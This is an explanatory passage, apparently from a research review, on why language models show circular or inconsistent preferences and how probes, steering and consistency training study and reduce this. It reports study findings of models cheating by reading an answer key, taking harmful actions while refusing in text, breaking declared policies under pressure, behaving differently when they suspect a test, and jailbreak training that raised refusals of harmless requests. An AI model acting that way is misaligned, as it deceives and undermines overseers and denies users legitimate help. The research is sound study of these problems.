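This result doesn't rule out every model with a single ordering, because the condition assumes equally strong noise for all options. Suppose three options have average values of 2, 1 and 0, with a variance of 8.5 for the best option and 0.5 for the other two. In the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues used, the best option then beats the worst 75% of the time, while the middle one beats the worst 84% of the time. That violates the condition even though there is only one ordering. But the Thurstone model can't produce a circle of majorities, since the option with the higher average always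 wins more than half the time. Circles with a clear majority at every step are therefore stronger evidence against a single ordering than shortfalls are.

### Wording, order and labels

A model may also respond to a feature of the question that has nothing to do with the options. Its choice then changes when that feature changes, and the contradictions disappear once the tester removes the feature's influence.

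Chawla and colleagues used two wordings, each with and without a role for the model to play, and presented each pair in both orders. They tested the resulting eight conditions separately. The excess shortfall appeared in all eight conditions for each of the 27 combinations of model and task they reported. Its median size ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car.

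Keeping the options in a fixed order is not enough by itself, because a model that leans towards the first option can still produce circular preferences. Suppose its true ranking is C, B, A, but the tester always lists A before B and C, and B before C. A moderate lean towards the first option can reverse the two close comparisons but not the wider one, so the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Averaging the answers from both orders cancels a constant lean, but the averaged answers in Chawla and colleagues' paper also failed the test, so a constant lean can't be the whole explanation.

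Labels are harder to rule out as a cause. The team labelled the options with random letters, but the published procedure draws the two letters once for each pair and keeps them for every repetition. A model that favours letters early in the alphabet can then seem to have inconsistent preferences among three options when it has no preference at all. If A is "D" against B as "T", B is "F" against C as "M", and C is "G" against A as "R", the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Swapping the order or rewording the question wouldn't change these choices, because each letter stays with its option. A tester can avoid this by drawing new letters for every question.

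### Disagreement among people

Language models learn from text by millions of authors and usually from the ratings of many people. Even if every rater is consistent, their combined ratings may not be. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, apply it to the training of language models. Suppose there are three equally common types of rater:

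| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

The ratings form a circle, as the company board's votes on three proposals did. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Developers often use such ratings to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, and the best-fitting scores are those for which each option's predicted win rates add up to its observed ones. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the condition for A is

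P(A over B) + P(A over C) = 2/3 + 1/3 = 1

Equal scores predict 1/2 for each comparison, which also adds up to 1. The same is true for B and C, so the reward model gives all three options the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes more generally that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options in the same order as their Borda counts.

The result changes if a comparison is missing, and the option the reward model ranks first depends on which one. If the data contain only A against B and B against C, the reward model learns odds of 2 to 1 at each step. It then predicts that A beats C at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time, although two thirds of raters prefer C. If A against B were missing instead, the model would rank B first, and if B against C were missing, it would rank C first.

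*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent people's preferences only if those preferences contain no circle. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability of a circle rises quickly towards one as the number of possible responses grows.

A reward model cannot pass on a complete circle of preferences (such as A over B, B over C, and C over A), because it gives the options equal scores, and training on equal scores doesn't change the language model's choices. But the raters' disagreement can still cause contradictions if different comparisons are missing on different topics, or if the language model learns the answers to individual comparisons directly, without a reward model.

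An experiment with survey questions suggests that training can even exaggerate a majority preference. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, varying each group's share from 0% to 100%. When the models answered directly, they leaned towards the majority more strongly than the data did, under all five training procedures. When they reasoned first, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data. The experiment had only two groups and no circular preferences, but a similar effect on Condorcet's raters would turn each two-thirds majority into a stronger preference in the model.

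If disagreement among people is the source, contradictions should be most common on divisive topics. *Incoherent Values?* offers some evidence of this. Without reasoning, an average of 38% of value-ladder curves about personal freedom and 40% of those about religion had no reversals, compared with 68% for life and species. The paper argues that noise alone would be spread evenly across topics, but noise has more effect where options are nearly tied. The comparison also uses only three ladders about personal freedom, one about religion and four about life and species. A more direct test would be to train a separate copy of a model on each group's ratings and see whether the contradictions disappear.

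### A mixture of orderings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model resembles a parliament, with several consistent orderings that take turns producing its answers. In their statistical model, each answer comes from ordering k with probability πₖ. The answer is then a coin toss with probability αₖ, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula for that ordering's scores θ:

P(i over j) = Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ))]

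The coin toss allows for models that refuse to judge and pick at random. The team fitted up to five orderings and reported an effective number, which gives less weight to rare ones. For example, human answers to the runaway-car dilemmas split into three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective number of 2.57. The models' numbers were:

| Model | Runaway car | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
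|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

\* The fitting procedure did not converge well.

The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains for the runaway car and half-lives. But in eight of the 28 cells, the effective number was 1.00 even though the contradictions exceeded noise. Something other than a mixture must explain those contradictions, such as the letters or a conflict between criteria.

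High estimates of the number of orderings are also uncertain. In simulations, the team recovered the orderings less accurately when there were five, and most of the error was in the rarest ones. They report good recovery for up to four, although their main set of simulations didn't include four. Since the fit allowed no more than five, DeepSeek's 4.89 could also be too low. The team adds that its method can't distinguish several orderings from a single ordering with noise that affects many comparisons at once.

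A model's preferences form a circle if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Testers can use win rates to detect some circles that a mix of stable rankings can't explain. Any single ranking of the three options agrees with at most two of these preferences. So if a model draws a ranking for each answer, with the same probabilities whichever pair it sees, the win rates for the three preferences add up to at most 200%. The raters in Condorcet's paradox reach exactly that limit. An assistant that makes each of the three circular choices 80% of the time reaches 240%, so it can't be drawing from a fixed mix of rankings.

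The models' orderings don't always match those of identifiable groups of people. The most common human ordering spares children and pregnant women, and the second most common spares doctors, executives and other high-status people. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the most common human one, but neither of Gemma 3 12B's main orderings matches either human ordering. This weakly supports the idea that the models inherited their orderings from different groups of raters.

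A model can also produce several orderings because its knowledge of the facts is unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its most common one. Of the triples involving Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7%. Putting the correct populations in the prompt tests for this cause. If the circular rankings disappear, the model lacked a reliable fact, and retraining its values would not fix the problem.

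### Conflicting rules

The rules developers write for a model's behavior can conflict. Suppose a support agent must follow customers' instructions and also protect them from losing data. A customer asks it to delete an account that holds the only copy of some photos. If some raters reward deletion and others reward refusal, the agent may learn to base its choice on a minor detail of the request. *Mind the Gap* cites earlier work showing that such conflicts are often left to raters and training algorithms to resolve.

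Contradictions caused by conflicting rules should occur mostly when two rules apply and recommend different actions. A tester can try adding an instruction that ranks the rules and, separately, an equally long instruction that doesn't. If only the ranking makes the agent's choices consistent, the conflict was probably the cause.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a way to find such conflicts. The researchers generated over 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values and gave them to twelve models. Where the models disagreed most, they broke the written rules 5 to 13 times as often. Some of these scenarios may have been harder, and disagreement between models does not show that any one of them contradicts itself, so the method is more useful for finding rules that need revision than for explaining a particular model's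 choices.

### Several goals learned together

Training can also teach one model several goals without teaching it how to weigh them. An agent might learn to value speed from one set of tasks, accuracy from another and low cost from a third. Condorcet's problem then arises inside the agent, with goals in place of raters:

| Goal | Best plan | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | Thorough | Cheap |
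| Accuracy | Thorough | Cheap | Fast |
| Low cost | Cheap | Fast | Thorough |

If the agent always picks the plan that does better on two of the three goals, it prefers the fast plan to the thorough one, the thorough plan to the cheap one, and the cheap plan to the fast one. Unlike a mixture, which follows one ordering at a time, this agent considers all three goals in every answer. It can make each of these three choices 100% of the time, so the three rates can add up to 300%.

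This kind of circle remains when the tester repeats the question, rewords it or relabels the options, but it changes when the tester changes the options themselves. If all three plans cost the same, the thorough plan beats the cheap one on both remaining goals and the other two comparisons are tied, so the circle disappears. Chawla and colleagues mention comparison on several dimensions as another explanation for circles, but they tested only the mixture.

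### Personas

A persona is the traits, values and stylistic habits that stay the same across one speaker's texts. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then mostly interact with. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the possibility that the Assistant is a patchwork of many speakers' traits, including values nobody intended it to have.

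If a model's inconsistency comes from its personas, its choices should be consistent within each persona but conflict between them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found that an evil persona's preferences tended to be the opposite of the Assistant's. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained a base model on stories whose characters had opposing preferences, then prompted it to play new characters. A helpful assistant took on the helpful character's preferences in all five pairs of opposing preferences, while a sarcastic character named Fred could show the opposite preferences.

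A model's persona can also shift without an instruction. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B moved away from its Assistant persona during a conversation with a simulated user in distress. A tester should ask the same questions after different conversations, then repeat them while holding the persona constant. If the contradictions disappear, the persona shift is a likely cause.

The value ladders allow the most direct comparison because they were also run on a base model, which has not had the post-training that selects the Assistant. Only 10.1% of GLM-4.5 Base's curves had no reversals, compared with 79.5% for the post-trained version without reasoning. The slides for *Incoherent Values?* present this as strong support for the view that a base model is a superposition of many personas.

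But part of this gap may arise because the team scored the two versions differently. The trend was upward in 87.4% of the base model's curves and 79.1% of those for the post-trained version without reasoning. The appendix of *Incoherent Values?* describes the base model's trend as pointing the wrong way, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The team also didn't measure whether the base model would rank the rungs in the same order when comparing them directly, so a dip may not contradict its own ranking.

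The question format may also put a base model at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues began all five of their training procedures by teaching their base models to answer with an option number. A fairer test would score both versions the same way and give the base model one persona at a time. If each persona's curves rose steadily but the curves without a fixed persona did not, that would support the superposition view.

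Personas may explain less about future models. *The persona selection model*, a LessWrong discussion, raises the question of whether models will stay persona-like as developers use more reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards.

### Context-dependent drives and whether they merge

Some researchers doubt that trained agents have a single set of objectives for these influences to disturb. They think values are drives that training strengthens in the situations where they led to reward, and that become active later in similar situations. An agent might avoid risks with a customer's database but take them in a practice environment because it never learned one attitude to risk for both.

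Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training produces a tangle of strange drives. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is less sure the drives will be so strange, since models learn human concepts such as honesty early in training. He adds that human behaviour also comes from a tangle of mechanisms, so the behaviour of the whole system is what matters. A model could therefore have many drives and still make consistent choices in the situations it actually meets.

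Researchers also disagree about whether more capable agents would merge their drives. *Value systematization* describes how an agent could do this by coming to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, an agent that has learned not to hide bugs, invent sources or mislead customers might start to treat all three as cases of honesty. According to the essay, agents could also acquire broad, misaligned goals this way.

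Supporters of merging argue that a capable agent would notice that its drives conflict and reorganize them to get more of what it wants. Sceptics reply that an agent can follow whichever drive is stronger at the moment, as people often do. They add that humans and other animals are intelligent without pursuing one fixed goal, and that replacing many drives with a single goal would make the agent give up things it currently values. Supporters answer that animals are poor evidence because they can't redesign their own minds, and that an agent that leaves its own drives alone could still build a successor with a single goal.

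Testers can look for merging drives by checking whether an agent makes the same trade-off at the same price in different contexts. Suppose an agent will pay $50 to get office supplies a day sooner but $90 to get a customer's order a day sooner, although a delay would cost the same in both cases. If that gap shrinks from one model to the next, the drives may be merging. The gap could also shrink because developers trained the newer model on such questions, so testers should include trade-offs that were not in its training.

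## Comparing a model's choices with its statements and internal states

A model can answer consistently without having one internal objective that produces its answers. Suppose a purchasing agent always picks the cheaper of two suppliers. It may be comparing prices, or it may be guessing which choice an examiner would approve of. These mechanisms give the same answers until the examiner favours the more expensive supplier. While the answers match, definitions based on behaviour can't distinguish the mechanisms. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, for example, Xu and Rivera (2024) call a system goal-directed if reward functions describe its behaviour well, whatever happens inside it.

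*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) shows that a good score can reveal little about how an agent decides. The benchmark tests whether agents know when to ask a user before acting. A three-line rule that only looks for certain words and phrases agreed with human judges on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But in 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, such as whether a deletion was permanent, the rule changed its decision in only 9, while the models changed theirs in 22 to 34. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so it is a counterexample and not a serious competitor to the models.

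A model's behaviour can also change while the task stays the same. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B looked at an answer key 38 percentage points more often after the researchers had repeatedly rejected its answers. The rejections may have changed how the model pursued its usual goal, but someone who saw only the cheating might infer that the goal itself was dishonest.

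To learn more about what produces a model's choices, a tester can compare them with the model's stated values and with its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The tester can also check whether an undisclosed goal stays the same over time.

### What a model says and what it does

In DelegationBench, each model first judged a proposed action, choosing whether to go ahead, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out themselves with simulated tools. All ten models checked with the user less often when carrying out tasks than when judging actions. One chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of its tasks.

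Part of this gap may come from the set-up, because the models didn't see the proposed action when they did the work themselves and could have found a milder one that needed no permission. The format of the question also affected the results. How often a given model chose to act varied by 4.2 to 52.5 percentage points across five equivalent ways of asking for its judgement. But the format with the largest effect differed between models, whereas all ten asked for permission less often when they moved from judgement to action.

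When Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit policy, their balanced accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake equally, was at least 97.3%, so they weren't simply unable to follow rules. The gap appeared where the user's instructions left room for interpretation, as they often do in real work.

An agent's words and actions can conflict within one response. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which a model answered a request with a substantive tool call. In 8.57% of them, the model took a harmful action while refusing or objecting in its text. The rate was 50.37% for Llama 4 Scout and about 1% for GPT-4.1, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model. A tester who read only the text would have recorded these cases as refusals.

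Asking an agent whether it is committed to a rule may not show whether it will follow the rule. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models declared strong or absolute commitment to their assigned policy in every run, then broke it under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the declarations hardly varied, they couldn't predict which runs would fail. More specific questions about what the policy required might have predicted failures better, but the study didn't include them.

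Some mismatches arise because the questions and the tasks measure different things. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the same conflicts between values as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and found very different priorities. The agent tasks left the conflict implicit, so an agent could neglect a value because it failed to recognize that the value was at stake. Agreement also depends on the answer options. *Mind the Gap* found that models' stated general values matched their forced choices in detailed scenarios much better when the models could give neutral answers about those values. When models could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many did so consistently, and agreement fell to around zero or below.

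A model's stated preferences do sometimes predict its effort. In *Value Leakage* (2026), three models had to send money to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error. They tended to keep trying longer for recipients they said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhou and Ackerman found that models worked no harder for outcomes they preferred, but wrote worse texts when success would fund something plainly harmful. Those texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated cause. A stated preference may therefore affect whether an agent persists or holds back without making it write better for outcomes it prefers.

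### Reading utilities from activations

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities they had fitted to forced choices inside the models. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from activations. For an outcome x, such a probe has the form

û(x) = w·h(x) + b

where h(x) is the list of activations the model produces when it reads the description of x, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.3 and 0.5 and a constant of 0.1, the predicted utility would be 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.2. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer. The team trained the probes to predict both the mean and the variance of each outcome's utility, then checked how well these predictions explained the model's choices.

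In small models, the probes did little better than chance. In Llama 3.3 70B, their accuracy approached that of the scores fitted directly to the choices. The comparison covered only three Llama models. The reported accuracy is also from whichever layer did best on the test data, which makes the probes look slightly better than they are.

A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain enough information to predict its preferences, but not that the model uses this information to choose. For example, a description of an asteroid impact will produce activations related to mass death, and models usually give low rankings to outcomes with many deaths. A probe could predict the low ranking from the topic alone, even if nothing in the model represented how good or bad the outcome was.

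Gilg and colleagues tested this alternative. They trained probes on choices between tasks and compared them with probes on a separate text-encoding model, which represents what a task is about but not how much the tested model likes it. Predicted and fitted utilities correlated at 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B on new tasks, and at 0.83 and 0.87 on topics the probes had never seen. Both probes predicted utilities better than the text-based ones did. When Gemma played an evil persona, its probe predicted higher utilities for harmful tasks than for harmless ones, while the text-based probe still predicted lower utilities for harmful tasks.

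The probe may measure something broader than preference, because it also separated true statements from false ones.

### Changing an internal value direction

Researchers have to change an internal state to find out whether it affects choices. They can do this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction defined by a probe's weights to the model's activations as it runs. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma towards one task and away from another. Gemma chose the first task about 1% of the time at the most negative multiple and about 99% of the time at the most positive. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

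This is good evidence that the direction can control the choice, though other mechanisms may also contribute when nobody is steering the model. The probe used to read preferences generalized best at layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which studied an agent in a simple grid world, reports that editing hidden representations had comparatively little effect even when probes could read them well.

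A model can also have one value direction but many conflicting objectives, because the direction seems to mark what is good by the standards of whichever character the model is playing. The direction that Gilg and colleagues found in the ordinary assistant also controlled the choices of six other personas, including an evil one. In open-ended conversations, steering along it appeared to make the evil persona more evil.

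In these experiments, steering acted on the descriptions of the options. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) tested whether an earlier internal state could influence a later choice without leaving any trace in the text. A model first wrote, without steering, short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then had it process the same text again, adding a positive or negative steering direction only during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

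The text was identical each time, and only the model's stored computations differed. In five of the seven models, positive steering still made choosing that zone more likely, and negative steering made it less likely. The effect was nearly absent in a base model and appeared mainly during preference training, a stage of post-training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

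Another version of the experiment weakens the case that these models were pursuing good states for themselves. When the passages described visits by a person called Maya, steering them moved the model's own choice about as much as before. The model seems to store the positive or negative state mainly as a property of the place.

One of the models, OLMo 2 32B, could also use a tool to remove steering. It did so on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 4% to 5% under positive steering and 7% under steering in random directions. In one conversation, it removed the steering while writing that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. That statement did not reflect how its internal state affected its actions, but the result does not show whether it experienced anything.

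### An unstated target

An agent may also have to keep a goal that it never writes down. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* with a version of the game twenty questions. They gave a model ten numbers or ten named things and told it to pick one secretly. A second model then asked yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had picked. The original game continued without this exchange, so the model's reply couldn't remind it of its choice.

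In one illustration, the target changes from an Arctic bear to a panda while every answer remains true of both animals. The guesser could not detect the change. The table shows how often the reported target changed from turn to turn for models without extended reasoning:

| Model | Numbers | Named things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 22.6% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.5% | 37.7% |
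| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12.3% |

All four models changed their reported target at least once in more than 95% of games. GPT-4o had a contradiction score of 0% in both versions of the game, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 81% in the version with numbers. Under the paper's formula, a higher score means fewer contradictions, but its discussion treats the score as a rate of violations. If the discussion is correct, GPT-4o's answers never contradicted each other, even though its reported target changed in nearly every game.

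These models may have seemed to lose their target because they never chose one. The conversation contained no record of a choice, so a model could play well by answering each question plausibly and picking an item that fit its answers only when asked to name one. Luo and colleagues set the temperature to zero for these models, which makes random sampling an unlikely explanation, but they relied on the models' own reports, not their activations. A tester could train a probe on the activations to identify the chosen item and check whether its reading stays the same throughout the game.

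Luo and colleagues studied models that are now old, but their method applies to any agent that has to remember an unstated priority, such as which of two customers to serve first. They found that the target shifted unless it appeared in the conversation, so developers should have their agents record such priorities.

### When a model suspects a test

All these comparisons take place in tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes one. Jhaveri and colleagues note that many standard safety evaluations rely on deceiving the model about its situation, so they reveal less once the model recognizes the deception. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the vending-machine simulation as a test, which may be why it placed only small orders.

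A model can suspect that it is being tested without mentioning it, because its visible reasoning may be incomplete. Signs of suspicion make consistent behaviour in tests weaker evidence about what the model will do when it believes nobody is checking. They don't show that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test, since it might have behaved the same way without that suspicion.

### A worked judgement

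Imagine that a company wants an agent to repair its servers. The agent says that protecting customers' data matters more to it than finishing quickly. The company's testers get these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Forced choices between a safer and a faster repair | Picks the safer one 95% of the time |
| 200 repairs with real tools on copies of the servers | Skips the backup in 36 (18%) |
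| The same repairs with a written rule to back up first | Skips the backup in 2 (1%) |
| Probe tested on unfamiliar kinds of repair | Predicts 88% of forced choices, against 71% for a text-based probe |
| Steering along the probe's direction | Moves the safer choice from 10% to 97%, but skipped backups stay between 17% and 19% |
| Repeated side question about which of five equally urgent servers comes next | The answer changes in 40% of repairs, although the agent's actions fit both answers |

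The testers can conclude that the agent's forced choices are consistent and that an internal state can control them, but not that this state governs its repairs, because steering hardly affected the backups. Jhaveri and colleagues propose that an internal state should be used to explain a model's behaviour only if it predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it, which this state does not. To estimate how often the agent will skip a backup, the company should use the 18% from the repairs, not the 95% from the questions.

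The agent can make backups and usually does when the written rule tells it to, so the company should include the rule in every assignment. The agent's answers about the next server keep changing, perhaps because it dropped a plan or never had one. The servers are equally urgent, so this does no harm unless another agent relies on the order. In that case, the first agent should write the order down.

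The agent may skip backups because many repairs in its training data skipped them, or because it underestimates the risk, so these results don't show that it secretly values speed or lied about its priorities. The testers could make backups instantaneous and run the repairs again. If the agent still skips 18% of them, saving time is probably not the reason. They should also compare this rate with the rate in logs of real repairs, because the agent may have been more careful than usual if it suspected it was being tested.

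## Training and designing models to be more consistent

Each cause of inconsistency calls for a different remedy:

| Cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|
| Random variation between runs | Combine several runs |
| Missing or unreliable facts | Put the facts in the prompt |
| Linked decisions made in separate sessions | Make them together or share a record |
| Conflicting rules or goals | State a priority or an exchange rate |
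| Wording, order or an irrelevant remark | Train the model to answer as it would without the cue |
| Stated values that don't match behaviour | Train one to fit the other |
| Shifting personas | Train one stable character |
| Contradictions that remain | Penalize them in training |

Developers should start with remedies that leave the model unchanged, because these are easy to reverse and retraining can alter behaviour unrelated to the contradiction.

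### More reasoning and repeated runs

The simplest change is to give a model time to reason. This raised the value-ladder scores of most models, and Andrews cites work in which models that used more reasoning broke the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions less often. But reasoning can also make some faults worse. In the investment questions, it made the order of the options matter more. Developers can ask the same questions at several reasoning budgets to see which contradictions become less common.

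Averaging k independent runs reduces only the variance:

error = bias² + variance/k

An agent with a bias² of 1 and a variance of 3 has an error of 4 in a single run and 2 when it averages three runs. Averaging more runs reduces the error further, but never below 1.

A majority vote can make a contradiction more likely. Suppose a model answers each question using one of Condorcet's three rankings (ABC, BCA or CAB), chosen at random. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A two thirds of the time each. A majority vote over 101 runs would return each of these preferences more than 99.9% of the time, so the combined answers would almost certainly be circular. It is safer to have each run rank all the options and then combine the rankings by Borda count, which here would give a three-way tie.

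Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging may be impractical for agents, because they often can't undo their actions. For example, an agent can't take back an email it has sent. Several copies of the agent can still vote before one of them takes an irreversible step, such as deleting a database. But this checks only that step, and all the copies start from a situation that earlier actions created. To compare entire runs, developers can run the agent on copies of the system it acts on, as long as those copies behave like the original.

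Linked decisions are best made together, as the stock forecasts showed. Andrews and Sarkar found that asking about an event and its opposite in the same prompt made answers more consistent, but combining two loosely related events made them less consistent. An agent's notes should therefore keep closely linked estimates, such as a project's total cost and the costs of its parts, side by side.

### Putting values in order

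An agent with several goals needs a rule for resolving conflicts between them, and the simplest is to rank the goals in strict order. If speed comes first, accuracy second and cost third, the assistant with three plans prefers fast to thorough, thorough to cheap, and fast to cheap, so its preferences no longer form a circle. But it would also spend any amount of money to save a minute.

An obvious way to soften the rule brings the circle back. Suppose the assistant ignores time differences of less than five minutes and then picks the cheaper plan:

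| Plan | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | $30 |
| B | 14 minutes | $20 |
| C | 18 minutes | $10 |

The assistant prefers B to A and C to B, because each is cheaper and only four minutes slower. But it prefers A to C, because C is eight minutes slower, which is too much to ignore. A fixed exchange rate between time and money avoids this cycle. If a minute is worth $1, plans A, B and C cost $40, $34 and $28 in total, so the assistant prefers C to B and B to A.

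OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI organizes the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of that, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight.

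This gives the support agent a starting point when a customer wants to delete an account that holds the only copy of some photos. The customer probably wants to close the account and keep the photos, so the agent should mention them before deleting anything. But naming a foundation settles fewer conflicts than a complete ranking or an exchange rate would. For example, it leaves open how blunt an honest answer can be before care for the user should soften it.

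OpenAI also retired much of the detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. With fewer rules, there are fewer pairs that can conflict, but a model's judgement may vary with the wording of a request. Developers can test for this by wording the same conflict in several ways and counting how often the model favours the same value. OpenAI is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

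### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to answer as they would without an irrelevant cue. They worked on two problems. Sycophancy is adopting a user's opinion even when it is wrong, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it would normally refuse. Their main method has three steps:

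- Developers write a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2?", and a wrapped version that adds a cue, such as the user saying they like the answer 5.
- The model answers the clean prompt.
- Developers train the model to give that same answer to the wrapped prompt.

The current model generates its own training answers, so developers don't need an answer key or text from an older model. In the sycophancy experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after training on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only to 89.1% after training on its own answers.

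A second method trains the activations instead of the answers. It minimizes the average of

‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h is the activations of the model in training and h₀ is those of the original model. The average covers all layers and the tokens that end both prompts. The two methods had different effects on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
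|---|---|---|---|
| Resists a user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Fulfils harmful requests in jailbreaks | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Training on answers stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. The harmless requests were chosen to look suspicious, so the refusal rate for ordinary users would be lower. The team expects that adding harmless requests to the training would reduce these refusals, but didn't test this.

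The method depends on having a clean prompt whose answer developers trust. When two suppliers swap places in a list, neither order is clean, and copying the answer from one order to the other could just spread the bias. A target that averages the answers from both orders would be better. The cue must also be irrelevant to the answer, unlike a user's remark that they are allergic to nuts. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a later variant that uses reinforcement learning and doesn't need exact pairs of prompts.

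### When training reinforces bad behaviour

Irpan and colleagues kept only those jailbreak examples where the model had refused the clean prompt. Without a filter like this, the same training can make a model behave badly in more situations. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency methods on models that they had first trained to misbehave in one of four ways:

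| Misbehaviour | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment: broadly harmful behaviour learned from a narrow set of bad examples | 72% |
| Reward hacking: exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored | 63% |
| Spurious correlations: relying on accidental patterns in the training data | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Sycophancy usually got worse. Training on activations had especially large effects, lowering reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average and raising sycophancy by 19. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes misbehaviour that varies and strengthens misbehaviour that is already stable. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while the reward hacking took many forms.

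Some of the methods generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score, such as the one the model is most confident in. If 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic, the highest-scoring of three will be sycophantic 66% of the time when sycophantic answers always score highest (1 − 0.7³), and 3% of the time when they always score lowest (0.3³). In the experiments, the scores mostly had little connection with misbehaviour, and training on a single unselected answer reduced reward hacking about as well as these methods did. Training on an unselected answer also didn't increase sycophancy, while several methods that selected or revised answers did.

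These results are consistent with those of Irpan and colleagues, whose models usually gave honest answers to clean prompts, because Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic and often answered even clean prompts sycophantically. Ordinary post-training also protected against the effect. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base Llama models but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions.

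Consistency training can also damage behaviour that nobody was trying to change. In a separate test, compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, although the average score stayed low, at 0.113. Africa and Mani recommend fixing stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and repeating the safety tests afterwards. They did not test scheming, but they expect it to be a stable, goal-directed fault, the kind this training might strengthen.

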